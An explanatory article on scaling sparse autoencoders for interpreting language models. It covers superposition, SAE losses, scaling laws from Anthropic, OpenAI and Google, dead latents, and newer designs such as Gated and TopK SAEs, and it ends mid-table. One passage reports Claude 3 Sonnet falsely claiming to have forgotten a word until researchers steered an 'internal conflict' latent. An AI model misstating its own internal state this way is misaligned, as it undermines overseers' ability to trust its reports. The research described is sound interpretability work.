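# Scaling sparse autoencoders, and whether interpretability becomes limited by compute

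## What a sparse autoencoder does, and what "compute-bound" would mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger network, usually a language model, to split those states into parts that people can interpret. SAEs are one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained network computes and how. The learned parts form a dictionary, and dictionaries have grown from thousands of entries to tens of millions. In 2024, OpenAI trained one with 16 million entries on GPT-4, and Anthropic trained one with 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet. Training at that size takes a lot of computation, and researchers disagree about whether using even more would bring correspondingly more understanding, partly because they disagree about what counts as understanding.

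### Activations and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. After every layer the model holds a list of numbers for each token, typically a few thousand, called the token's activation vector. The model that produces these vectors is called the subject model. Transformers, the networks behind almost all current language models, carry these numbers in a running total called the residual stream. Each layer reads the total, computes something from it and adds the result back. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced an open collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. A small error in the residual stream can make the model's predictions much worse, whereas even a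 large error in one layer's own contribution is a small error in the total.

Most numbers in the vector do not stand for a single concept. Many individual neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation rests on two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that the model represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of activations. An activation vector is then a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. The superposition hypothesis is that the model represents more features than the space has dimensions.

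A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions are allowed to overlap slightly. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, the features whose directions overlap with it appear slightly active too. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a very small network trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Interference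 is tolerable when features are rare because they are seldom active at the same time.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an even smaller example, in which the single number h = f₁ − f₂ stores two features, each present with probability p. A positive h indicates the first feature and a negative h the second. The scheme fails only when both are present and cancel out, which happens with probability p². If p is 0.01, that is one input in ten thousand. A linear readout of h recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. Recovery therefore needs a nonlinear step, such as the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

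Elhage and his co-authors thought it very unclear how much of their toy result would carry over to real networks. Also, the experimenter chose the features in the toy network, but nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model. An SAE is an attempt to estimate that list from the activations alone.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero. The decoder turns z back into an approximation of x, written x̂. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the OpenAI study, give the baseline version as:

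z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Each entry of z is a latent, with a row in the matrix W_enc that determines what it responds to and a column in W_dec that is its direction. The two b terms are learned offsets. The first part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second part, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher sets. It pushes most activations to zero. If the directions could be any length, training could make the penalty negligible by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. Gao and colleagues therefore rescale every direction to length one after each training step. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its latent's direction.

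A latent is something the SAE learned, while a feature is something the subject model is thought to represent. A latent may match a feature, part of one, or none. Templeton and colleagues, like much of the earlier literature, call both "features". Lieberum and colleagues adopted "latent" to avoid the confusion.

Suppose each activation vector has two numbers and the dictionary has four latents. Let x = (2, 1), b_pre = 0, and every entry of b_enc be −1, and let each encoder row equal its latent's direction. The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction, subtracts 1, and sets negative results to zero.

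| Latent | Direction | Match with x | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | 1 |
| 4 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.0 | 0 |

Latents 1 and 3 are active. The decoder adds their directions, (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8), and returns x̂ = (1.6, 0.8). This differs from x by (0.4, 0.2), so the squared error is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. With λ = 0.8, the penalty is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and the loss is 1.80.

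The same two latents could have rebuilt x exactly, with activations of 1.25 each. But the penalty would then have been 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.00, so the exact copy has a higher total loss than the imperfect one. This is a known defect of the L1 penalty, which shrinks every activation towards zero. Later designs use activation functions that limit the number of active latents more directly.

Two of the four measurements that recur in the literature on SAEs are width and L0. Width, written n, is the number of latents in the dictionary, which is 4 in this example. L0 is the number of latents active on a token, averaged over many tokens. On the example token, 2 latents are active. When the design fixes this number in advance, researchers write it as k. In the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained, with widths from one million upwards, L0 stayed below 300.

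Normalised error is the squared reconstruction error divided by the error of always guessing the mean activation. If the mean in the example is (0, 0), guessing it gives a squared error of 2² + 1² = 5, so the normalised error is 0.20 / 5 = 0.04. Researchers usually average both errors over many tokens before dividing. Lieberum and colleagues call the same quantity the fraction of variance unexplained, and note that it measures only how well the SAE copies the activations. To learn whether the missing part matters to the subject model, they replace the real activation with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

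A dead latent is one that has stopped activating, usually defined as not having activated over 10 million tokens. It takes up space in the dictionary but contributes nothing to reconstructions.

These numbers don't measure whether the latents mean anything. If we add a fifth latent to the example, pointing exactly along (2, 1), that latent alone can reconstruct x. If we do the same for every other activation vector, reconstruction is perfect with one active latent per token, but we learn nothing because the dictionary only lists the model's activation vectors. Gao and colleagues describe this limiting case and conclude that a better trade-off between error and sparsity is not always an improvement.

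### A power law with a floor

The cost of training an SAE grows with the product of its width and the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues found that, when they split a compute budget between the two in the best way, the training loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. Gao and colleagues obtained substantially better fits to their errors when they added a constant. The general form is

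y = a·C^(−b) + e

where y is the error, C is the compute, a sets the scale, b is the exponent and e is the floor. The same form serves for width, with n in place of C. The term a·C^(−b) is the reducible part, which shrinks as compute grows, and e is the error that remains at any budget.

The exponent b determines how fast the error falls as compute grows. Doubling the compute multiplies the reducible part of the error by 2^(−b), so halving that part takes 2^(1/b) times the compute. That is twice the compute if b is 1, four times if b is 0.5, and 1,024 times if b is 0.1. The error also can't fall below the floor, however much compute is used. If the normalised error is 0.30, the floor is 0.20 and b is 0.1, doubling the compute reduces the error to about 0.293, and a thousandfold increase reduces it to 0.25.

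Exponents for real SAEs are towards the low end of this range. Gao and colleagues published a joint fit for GPT-4 in which the width exponent depends on k, and their parameters imply an exponent of about 0.16 at k = 32. Halving the reducible error at that sparsity would take roughly 70 times as many latents, and more than 70 times the compute, because wider SAEs also needed more tokens to converge.

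Both b and e deserve some caution. Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, and suggested that it might come from unstructured noise in the activations, which a dictionary can hardly compress. Shi and colleagues stress that the floor is extrapolated beyond the widths anyone measured, and that nobody has proved it irreducible for all methods. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) note in *The Geometric Wall* that if a floor exists and the fitted curve leaves it out, the exponent comes out too small. They fitted curves to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models and found that the exponent varies from layer to layer, so an exponent from one layer of one model is weak evidence about the rest. They could estimate a floor at only six layers, because most layers had SAEs of only two widths.

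### What "compute-bound" means

Interpretability is compute-bound if additional computation would increase understanding of the subject models more than additional labour or better methods would. For example, a laboratory with money left over is compute-bound if spending it on processor time would add more understanding than hiring another researcher or funding a year's work on a better training method. High costs do not establish that interpretability is compute-bound, because researchers can learn very little from an expensive run. A falling loss curve does not establish it either, because a better method might have lowered the loss further for the same money.

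"Compute" also covers several kinds of work, and it can be short for one without being short for the others. The first is producing activations by running the subject model over billions of tokens. The activations can be saved to disk and reused, and Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing them for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than generating them again. The second is training the dictionaries. Training produces a set of directions without labels, so the third is explaining the latents. In automated interpretation, a language model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes an explanation, and a test then scores how well the explanation predicts the latent's activity elsewhere. Gao and colleagues wanted to check precision, meaning how often a latent fires where its explanation predicts it will. They judged it extremely expensive to have GPT-4 make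 the predictions, so they used a method that needs little compute but can express only simple token patterns.

Labour is the most obvious alternative to compute as the limiting factor. Gao and colleagues report that a naive implementation can run ten times slower than their optimised one at the largest scales, so better engineering could meet at least some of the apparent need for processors. Another alternative is method. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, surveyed 138 studies and concluded that an SAE can miss a feature because it makes a false assumption about geometry, allots active latents poorly, was trained on text that lacks the concept, or has an encoder that fails to find the best combination of latents. More training on the same text with the same design does not fix several of these problems.

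The remaining obstacle is the lack of an agreed measure of understanding. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had no gold standard for the quality of a dictionary and used the training loss as a proxy, and Lieberum and colleagues saw no consensus on a reliable metric. This had not changed much two years later. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four outcomes that studies often run together: whether the SAE recovers the right structure, whether the descriptions of its latents make correct predictions, whether an explanation identifies computations the model uses, and whether the latents help with a practical task. Success at one does not guarantee success at another. The available metrics also do not agree well. Shi and colleagues report an audit by Chanin (2026) in which the rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 when the dictionaries differed in architecture and only 0.08 when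 they differed in a single training setting.

The claim that compute buys *proportionally* more understanding requires an agreed measure of understanding, U, that doubles when compute, C, doubles. If U grows as C^s, the claim is that s equals 1. A field could still be compute-bound with an s of only 0.1, if more labour and new methods would increase U even less.

One candidate for U is the number of features in a dictionary, which theory gives a reason to expect will grow less than proportionally with the dictionary's width, n. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) assumes that the frequency of the subject model's i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and that giving a feature m latents reduces its error as m^(−β). The best allocation then gives common features many latents and the rarest none. If β is smaller than α, the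 number of features that receive any latent grows only as n^((1+β)/(1+α)). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 0.75, and doubling the width increases the number of features by about 68%. Whether real dictionaries behave this way is an empirical question.

Researchers disagree about where the effort should go. Some want much wider dictionaries, arguing that large models contain far more features than any SAE has yet captured. Others expect better architectures and training objectives to help more than extra width. Sceptics expect little understanding from dictionaries of any size and prefer simpler tools such as probes, which are classifiers trained on activations to detect one labelled concept. Still others would use the compute for automated interpretation, in which language models explain the latents in existing dictionaries.

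## The case for larger dictionaries

The case for larger dictionaries rests mainly on two projects from 2024. Anthropic published a dictionary with 34 million latents on 21 May, and OpenAI published one with 16 million in June. Most earlier SAEs were small and were trained on small models. Anthropic's previous dictionary was for a one-layer transformer, and Templeton and colleagues recall a major concern at the time that the method might not scale to state-of-the-art models.

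Both projects succeeded on production models, and their results suggest an argument for training larger dictionaries. A model with abilities as broad as GPT-4's probably represents a very large number of features, so a faithful dictionary has to be very large too. Reconstruction error falls smoothly as dictionaries grow, so a laboratory can estimate how much a larger dictionary will reduce the error before training it. Researchers can reuse a trained dictionary for any question about the same activations. Gao and colleagues reported that a large fraction of their latents' activations, especially on GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning. They thought that better techniques and "greater scale", in both latents and training tokens, could overcome this.

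### Anthropic's three dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose the residual stream partly because its vectors have fewer dimensions than those inside the model's MLP blocks (the part of each layer that processes every token separately), so training takes less compute. They chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract features there.

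All three SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. Because this is a shared lower bound, it doesn't show how much the extra width reduced the error. The effective increase in width was also smaller than the nominal one, because only about 12 million of the largest dictionary's latents were still alive at the end of training.

A fixed compute budget can train a wider dictionary for fewer steps or a narrower one for more steps. Training uses each activation only once, so more steps also require more data. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with many combinations of width and steps, keeping the learning rate and batch size fixed, and looked for the lowest loss at each budget. The best width and the best number of steps both grew roughly as power laws in compute, with width growing somewhat faster. The team used this analysis to set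 the number of steps for the 34-million-feature run. They also found that the best learning rate fell as the budget grew, and extrapolated that trend to the larger runs.

Templeton and colleagues didn't publish the exponents. If, to use invented numbers, the best width grew as C^0.6 and the best number of steps as C^0.4, where C is compute, a laboratory with 100 times the compute should train about 16 times as many latents for about 6 times as many steps. They warned that the balance might change at budgets larger than those they tested.

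One of the latents fires on misspelt variable names in Python, similar bugs in C and Scheme, division by zero, and invalid inputs to functions, but not on misspellings in English prose. When the researchers forced it to a high value on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they forced it to a strongly negative value on code with a bug, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. The SAEs were trained only on text, yet some of their latents also fire on images of the things they respond to in text. These results were good evidence that dictionaries could work on a production model. The evidence for making them larger was that the larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts than the smaller ones did.

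### The lowest error for a given budget

Gao and colleagues used a TopK design, which keeps the k largest latent activations on each token and sets the others to zero. This directly limits the number of active latents, so the main training loss is the squared error, without an L1 penalty. They used activations on 64-token passages from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, and measured the error's scaling in two ways.

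The first, written L(C), is the lowest error that can be reached with a compute budget C, whether or not training has finished improving the dictionary. It is the method that researchers had already used to plan the pretraining of language models. The conference version of the paper, which Gao and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, gives the fit for GPT-4 as

L = 0.09 + 0.056·C^(−0.084)

where L is the normalised error and C is a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. The formula gives an error of 0.41 for a billionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, 0.31 for a ten-millionth and 0.24 for a hundred-thousandth. These values match the range of errors they plotted, although their smallest SAEs were off the trend.

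This fit has a floor of 0.09 and an exponent of 0.084. With that exponent, halving the reducible error (the error above the floor) takes 2^(1/0.084), or about 3,800, times as much compute. Doubling the compute removes less than 6% of the reducible error, and a tenfold increase removes about 18%.

This is far from proportional, but a supporter of scale can reasonably reply that SAEs start from very little compute. If an SAE used a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, its budget could grow 3,800-fold and still be only about 4% of GPT-4's. The formula predicts that this would reduce the error from 0.24 to 0.16. A large laboratory could devote that much compute to one layer of an important model. Beyond that, the returns become very poor. Training an SAE with as much compute as GPT-4 itself would lower the predicted error only to 0.15. Both predictions extend the curve thousands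 of times beyond the budgets marked on the published chart, so they only illustrate what the fit implies.

### Training until the error stops falling

Gao and colleagues' other measure, L(N), is the reconstruction error after training has converged, meaning that further training would barely reduce it. It is the lowest error their method can reach at a given width, regardless of compute. In practice, they would stop training after the most compute-efficient point but before convergence. The best learning rate for L(N) was about four times smaller than for L(C), and the largest learning rate at which training still converged fell in proportion to 1/√n.

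The number of tokens needed for convergence grew approximately as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, where n is the number of latents. Compute per token grows in proportion to n, so total compute for GPT-4 grows as about n^1.65. At that rate, doubling the number of latents takes about 1.6 times as many tokens and 3.1 times as much compute. Going from 1 million latents to 16 million takes about 6 times as many tokens and nearly 100 times as much compute.

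The same relation, in which compute C grows as n^1.65, implies that as the budget increases, width n grows as C^0.61 and the number of tokens as C^0.39. Width also grew faster than data in Anthropic's analysis, although Anthropic sought the lowest loss at each budget, while OpenAI trained to convergence.

Gao and colleagues point out that this trend can't continue indefinitely. Each token activates only k of the n latents, so T tokens give each latent an average of kT/n chances to learn. If T grows as n^0.65 and k stays the same, that average shrinks toward zero as n^(−0.35). At some width, the number of tokens will therefore have to grow at least as fast as n, and compute at least as fast as n².

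Some tokens are also more useful for training than others. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) models how activation diversity and dictionary width interact, adapting a method from language-model research in which repeated training data counts for less than new data. If activations are too repetitive, a wider dictionary may learn little more from them, however long it is trained.

OpenAI trained its largest SAE, which has 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens, but not to convergence. Gao and colleagues say that compute constraints prevented them from training it to L(N), so they left it out of that series. The run was short of compute in the narrow sense that a longer run would have lowered the error, though it might not have taught them more about GPT-4.

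### How width and sparsity interact

The error depends on k as well as on width. The joint law that Gao and colleagues fitted to converged SAEs on GPT-4 is:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

with α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The first term is the reducible error and the second is the floor. For a fixed k, the reducible error is a power law in width, with an exponent of 0.017 + 0.042 ln k.

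At k = 128, ln k is 4.85, so the exponent is 0.017 + 0.042 × 4.85 = 0.22 and the floor is exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × 4.85) = 0.177. Increasing the width from 1 million latents (2^20) to 16 million (2^24) lowers the reducible error from 0.100 to 0.054 and the total error from 0.277 to 0.231. This removes almost half of the reducible error but only about a sixth of the total. If both SAEs train to convergence, the larger one takes nearly 100 times as much compute.

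The same coefficients give the following values for other choices of k:

| k | Width exponent | Floor | Error at 1M latents | Error at 16M latents | Increase in width that halves the reducible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 71 times |
| 128 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 23 times |
| 512 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 12 times |

Extra width helps more when more latents may be active. Allowing more active latents also lowers the error by itself. At 1 million latents, raising the number active per token (k) from 128 to 512 reduces the error to 0.22, slightly below the error with 16 million latents at k = 128. But the description of each token becomes four times as long, which makes it harder for a person to follow. The law applies only when k is small compared with the length of the activation vector, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches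 that length.

The numbers for 1 million and 16 million latents are extrapolations. The published chart of the joint law shows widths of around 10,000 and 100,000 latents and doesn't reach a million. Zaher and colleagues add that the law comes from a single layer.

The floor is uncertain even within OpenAI's own results. The fit to compute puts it at 0.09, whereas the joint law puts it between 0.16 and 0.20 for every k in the table. The joint law's floor falls to 0.09 only when several hundred thousand latents are active on each token, which is not a realistic value of k. More compute could reduce the error of the 16-million-latent SAE in the example by up to 0.14 if the floor is 0.09, but by only about 0.05 if it is 0.18.

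*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fits an extended version of OpenAI's formula to different SAEs, covering the case where researchers sort a dictionary's latents and keep only the first g. The extended law fitted TopK SAEs of about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents well, with an R² of 0.978 on logarithmic scales, though that covers only a fourfold range of widths. The added terms mean its coefficients can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, but they imply that the first g latents of a wider dictionary reconstruct activations less well than the first g of a narrower one. Widening a dictionary thus seems to change the latents it would have had anyway, as well as adding new ones.

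### Larger subject models need wider dictionaries

Gao and colleagues also tested the effect of subject model size by training SAEs on a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup but spanned roughly six orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. With k fixed at 32, larger subject models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error. The exponent was also worse for larger models, so each further increase in width removed a smaller share of the reducible error.

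Supporters of scale therefore expect that dictionaries must keep growing. A width that is adequate for one generation of models gives a higher error on the next, so a laboratory that never widens its dictionaries will understand each new model less well than the last, at least as measured by reconstruction. Gao and colleagues also tended to find more complex latents in GPT-4 than in GPT-2 small. Their examples from GPT-2 small include a latent that fires when an unexpected token breaks a repeated pattern and another that fires inside quotation marks. Some of the GPT-4 latents respond to the same concept in several languages or to technical ideas such as algebraic rings.

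However, the worse exponent means that the dictionary must grow more to achieve the same reduction in error. If the exponent fell from 0.20 to 0.15, for example, halving the reducible error would require a dictionary about 100 times wider, rather than 32 times. The exponent may be worse partly because k was held at 32. A larger model may use more features on each token, so a limit of 32 active latents would restrict it more than it would a small model. The joint law suggests that raising k would improve the exponent, but this would again make each description longer.

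### A one-time cost for millions of directions

Templeton and colleagues give another reason to train a large dictionary, even when each improvement in how well it copies activations takes a lot of compute. The dictionary only has to be trained once, and it produces millions of directions. Finding the right direction for a particular purpose then takes little time or compute, typically one or a few well-chosen prompts. The usual alternatives are to train a probe or to construct a steering vector, which is a direction that researchers add to the activations to change what the model does. Both may need a separate dataset for every concept.

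Suppose a dictionary costs D to train, finding a latent in it costs s, and building a dataset and probe for one concept costs p. The dictionary is cheaper once researchers need more than D/(p − s) concepts. With invented prices of $1 million for the dictionary, $50 for a search and $500 for a probe, the threshold is about 2,200 concepts. The argument is therefore strong for a laboratory that expects to study thousands of concepts in one model, but weak for someone who wants to detect a single behaviour.

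A dictionary can also contain concepts that nobody expected, whereas a probe can find only a concept that someone has thought of. In one of Anthropic's experiments, the researchers asked Sonnet to forget a word, which a transformer can't do while the word is still in its context. Sonnet claimed to have forgotten it. Just before the reply, a latent that usually fires on internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the researchers set this latent to twice its normal maximum activation, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget information. Templeton and colleagues say they might not have predicted this latent's role in advance.

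They also cite research on a model trained to play the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for directions that represented whether a square held a black or a white piece. The model instead represented whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. With a dictionary, no one would have had to guess the right description first.

Templeton and colleagues also made a small direct comparison between latents and probes. For several concepts, they took the same few examples they had used to find a latent, and subtracted the activations on the negative examples from those on the positive ones. They couldn't interpret any of the resulting directions by looking at the texts that activated them most. In most cases, adding the direction to the activations also failed to change the model's behaviour as expected, even where the latent worked. This is a fair test of what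 can be done with a handful of examples, but probes are normally trained on far more data. They wrote that it remained to be seen whether the latents' advantage would matter in practice.

The "one-time cost" recurs for each additional layer and may recur for each new version of the model. Anthropic's dictionaries cover one layer of the version of Claude 3 Sonnet released in March 2024. The argument also supports training a dictionary more strongly than it supports training a wider one. Extra latents justify the extra compute only if researchers will want to use some of them, and the latents for errors in code and for internal conflict both came from the smallest of the three dictionaries.

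### Why a lower error can mislead

Every scaling curve in this argument compares dictionaries of different widths by their reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues called this approach "arguably unprincipled" when they introduced L(C). Lower prediction error is an improvement in itself for a language model, because people want its predictions, but reconstruction in an SAE is only a means of learning the latents. A wider dictionary also has an easier task, because it can pass more information from the encoder to the decoder.

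With k = 128, the encoder passes the decoder the identities of the 128 active latents and their activation values. Choosing 128 latents out of 1 million conveys about 1,840 bits, and choosing 128 out of 16 million conveys about 2,350, so the wider dictionary has roughly 500 more bits to describe each token, before counting the activation values. We would expect its error to be lower even if its latents were no more meaningful. This also applies to converged SAEs, so L(N) has the same problem.

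A lower error could still be a useful sign if it usually came with better latents, and there is some evidence that it does. Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries with low loss tended to have interpretable latents and fewer dead ones, at least with the penalty setting they used. Gao and colleagues found that their other measures of quality generally improved with width. But loss is still a proxy, so the curves are good evidence that more compute predictably improves reconstruction, and only indirect evidence that it improves understanding.

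### Since 2024

As of October 2026, Anthropic's 34-million-latent SAE still appears to be the widest published for a language model, though this is hard to confirm. Laboratories may have trained wider ones without publishing them.

The computing resources needed to train a dictionary of a given width have continued to fall. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire of the interpretability company Goodfire reports fitting an SAE with 1,048,576 latents on a single GPU, the same width as Anthropic's smallest dictionary in 2024. The method stores and processes most of the numbers at lower precision but leaves the optimiser state, the running record that training uses to decide each update, unchanged. chanind-goodfire argues that a dictionary with more features captures more of what the model represents, and names GPU memory as the limit on size. The experiments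 covered eleven combinations of precision on one layer each of two small models, so they don't show whether the savings would carry over to a dictionary of 34 million latents on a much larger model.

Google has focused on covering more of each model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes SAEs for every layer and sub-layer of five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The largest dictionary at any one location appears to have about a million latents. In Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the release for the 4-billion-parameter model, four layers have SAEs in many widths and levels of sparsity, while the sets that cover every layer have a smaller range. *Gemma Scope 2* also includes crosscoders, dictionaries trained on four layers at once, and cross-layer transcoders, which reconstruct the outputs of all the model's MLP blocks from the residual stream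 just before each block.

The stated purpose of these additions is to let researchers follow a computation through several layers, which a very wide dictionary at one layer can't do. Google's choice shows that dictionaries can use more compute without each one getting wider. It is weaker evidence on whether 34 million latents were too many or too few for Claude 3 Sonnet, because OpenAI's results suggest that models as small as most of the Gemma 3 series can reach the same error with narrower dictionaries.

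## The case for better methods over greater width

Many researchers expect more from a better training method than from a wider dictionary. They argue that every latent takes compute to train, but a poor method leaves some latents unused and gives others the wrong directions. Most of the changes they propose add little compute, so their case depends on how much extra width it would take to match each change, and on whether the change improves the latents or only reduces reconstruction error.

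### Dead latents

Dead latents are the clearest example. About 65% of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary were dead at the end of training, which left about 12 million working. In OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million, only 7% were dead, which left about 15 million. OpenAI therefore had more working latents in a dictionary about half as wide.

A latent normally learns only from tokens on which it is active. If it stops firing on all tokens during training, it gets no further signal and stays dead. Gao and colleagues found that the share of dead latents grows as dictionaries get wider. When they trained a dictionary of about 2 million latents on GPT-2 small without any remedy, up to 90% died. They credit two changes for most of the reduction in dead latents.

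The first is transposed initialisation. Gao and colleagues start each latent's encoder row pointing the same way as its decoder direction, though the two can diverge during training. Each latent therefore begins by writing the direction it detects. If the row and direction were unrelated, a latent would often add error when it fired, and training would probably push it to stop firing.

The second is an auxiliary loss, which gives dead latents something to learn:

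1. Training flags the latents that are currently dead.
2. It computes the error that the live latents leave, e = x − x̂.
3. It picks the dead latents with the highest encoder values, typically 512 of them, and uses them to build an approximation of that error, ê.
4. It adds ‖e − ê‖² to the main loss, multiplied by a small constant, typically 1/32.

The auxiliary loss trains dead latents to supply what the rest of the dictionary is missing, and it adds about 10% to the computation. If only 7% of the latents in Anthropic's dictionary had died, it would have had more than 31 million live latents instead of 12 million at the same width.

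However, the comparison between the two laboratories is loose, because they used different subject models, layers, widths and levels of sparsity, any of which could affect how many latents die. Replacing the L1 penalty does not explain the difference, since Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs with an L1 penalty, and these had no more dead latents than their own design. On GPT-2 small, they revived dead latents in those SAEs by resampling, an older technique that resets dead latents several times during training. A live latent also isn't necessarily useful, since firing once in 10 million tokens is enough to count as alive.

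### How the L1 penalty distorts a dictionary

How far the L1 penalty shrinks an activation depends on λ. Suppose an activation vector is exactly *a* times the direction of one latent. The SAE has to choose an activation f for that latent, and its loss is

(a − f)² + λf

which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. If a and λ are both 1, the best choice is 0.5, half the true value. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, use this example to show that shrinkage occurs even when the SAE could have copied the activation perfectly. A smaller λ reduces the shrinkage but allows more latents to be active.

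Two groups found that scaling the activations back up after training recovers only part of the loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of an SAE trained with the L1 penalty and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but accounted for only a small part of the improvement their own design achieved. Gao and colleagues kept the decoder and the set of active latents fixed and solved for the activations that gave the lowest error. The activations of the L1-trained SAEs rose on average, which is consistent with shrinkage, but much of the gap to the newer design remained. The penalty therefore seems to affect which directions the SAE learns and when its latents fire, which rescaling can't repair.

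ReLU also causes a problem by letting through every positive value. Suppose the encoder outputs 3 when a feature is present and up to 0.5 when it is absent. The latent is then weakly active on many tokens that lack the feature. Lowering the encoder's offset by 0.5 removes these false positives, but it also reduces the true activation to 2.5. It would be better to decide whether the latent is active without shrinking its value. The four main replacements for the original design all do this in some form.

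### Gated SAEs

A Gated SAE computes a gate and a magnitude for each latent. The gate is 1 if a weighted sum of the input is above zero and 0 otherwise. The magnitude is an ordinary ReLU output. The latent's activation is their product, so the sparsity penalty can act on the gate without shrinking the magnitude. The gate and the magnitude use the same encoder direction, with a separate scale and offset, so the design adds only two parameters per latent.

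The gate is hard to train because it jumps from 0 to 1. Training adjusts a parameter using its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the parameter changes, and the gradient of a jump is zero almost everywhere. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore apply the L1 penalty to the positive part of the weighted sum that controls the gate. They also use these values to reconstruct the input a second time, which trains the gate to open for latents that improve the reconstruction. This second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the penalty does not distort the real decoder's directions. Performance fell when they let this extra task update the decoder.

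Each training step of a Gated SAE takes up to 50% more compute, so the SAEs with the old design had 50% more latents to make the comparison fair. The Gated SAEs still did better at every site tested in Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B and a one-layer model. At many sites they needed only half as many active latents to preserve the subject model's predictions equally well. This is direct evidence for putting method first, because with the same compute, the gated design improved the SAEs more than extra width did.

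Some of the advantage may come from the old SAEs having many weakly active latents, which raise L0 and contribute little. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that removing these after training might close part of the gap with little extra compute. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU SAE with a low penalty and then limiting the active latents at test time sometimes works better than training it with a higher penalty.

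### TopK and BatchTopK

OpenAI's TopK SAEs keep only the k largest latent values on each token. With 32,768 latents, they gave a better trade-off between error and sparsity than ReLU SAEs, and about the same as Gated SAEs. Gao and colleagues also wrote simple rules to predict when each latent in GPT-2 small should fire. The share of actual activations that these rules predicted was more than 1.5 times as large for TopK SAEs as for ReLU SAEs, and the rules' precision was only slightly lower. This suggests that TopK latents have fewer activations with no clear reason.

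The drawback of TopK is that it gives every token exactly k active latents, however simple or complicated the token is. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens instead. In a batch of B tokens, BatchTopK keeps the B × k largest activations, so some tokens can have more than k active latents and others fewer.

This would make a latent's activation depend on which other tokens are in the batch. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold. They record the smallest activation kept in each of several batches, average these values, and set any activation below the average to zero.

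The table applies each rule to the same encoder values for two tokens and four latents. The last row uses JumpReLU, which is discussed later and has a separate threshold for each latent. Here the thresholds are 1, 1, 3.5 and 0.1.

| Rule | Token A: 5, 4, 3, 0.4 | Token B: 2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5, 4, 3, 0.4 | 2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 5, 4, 0, 0 | 2, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
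| JumpReLU | 5, 4, 0, 0.4 | 2, 0, 0, 0.2 |

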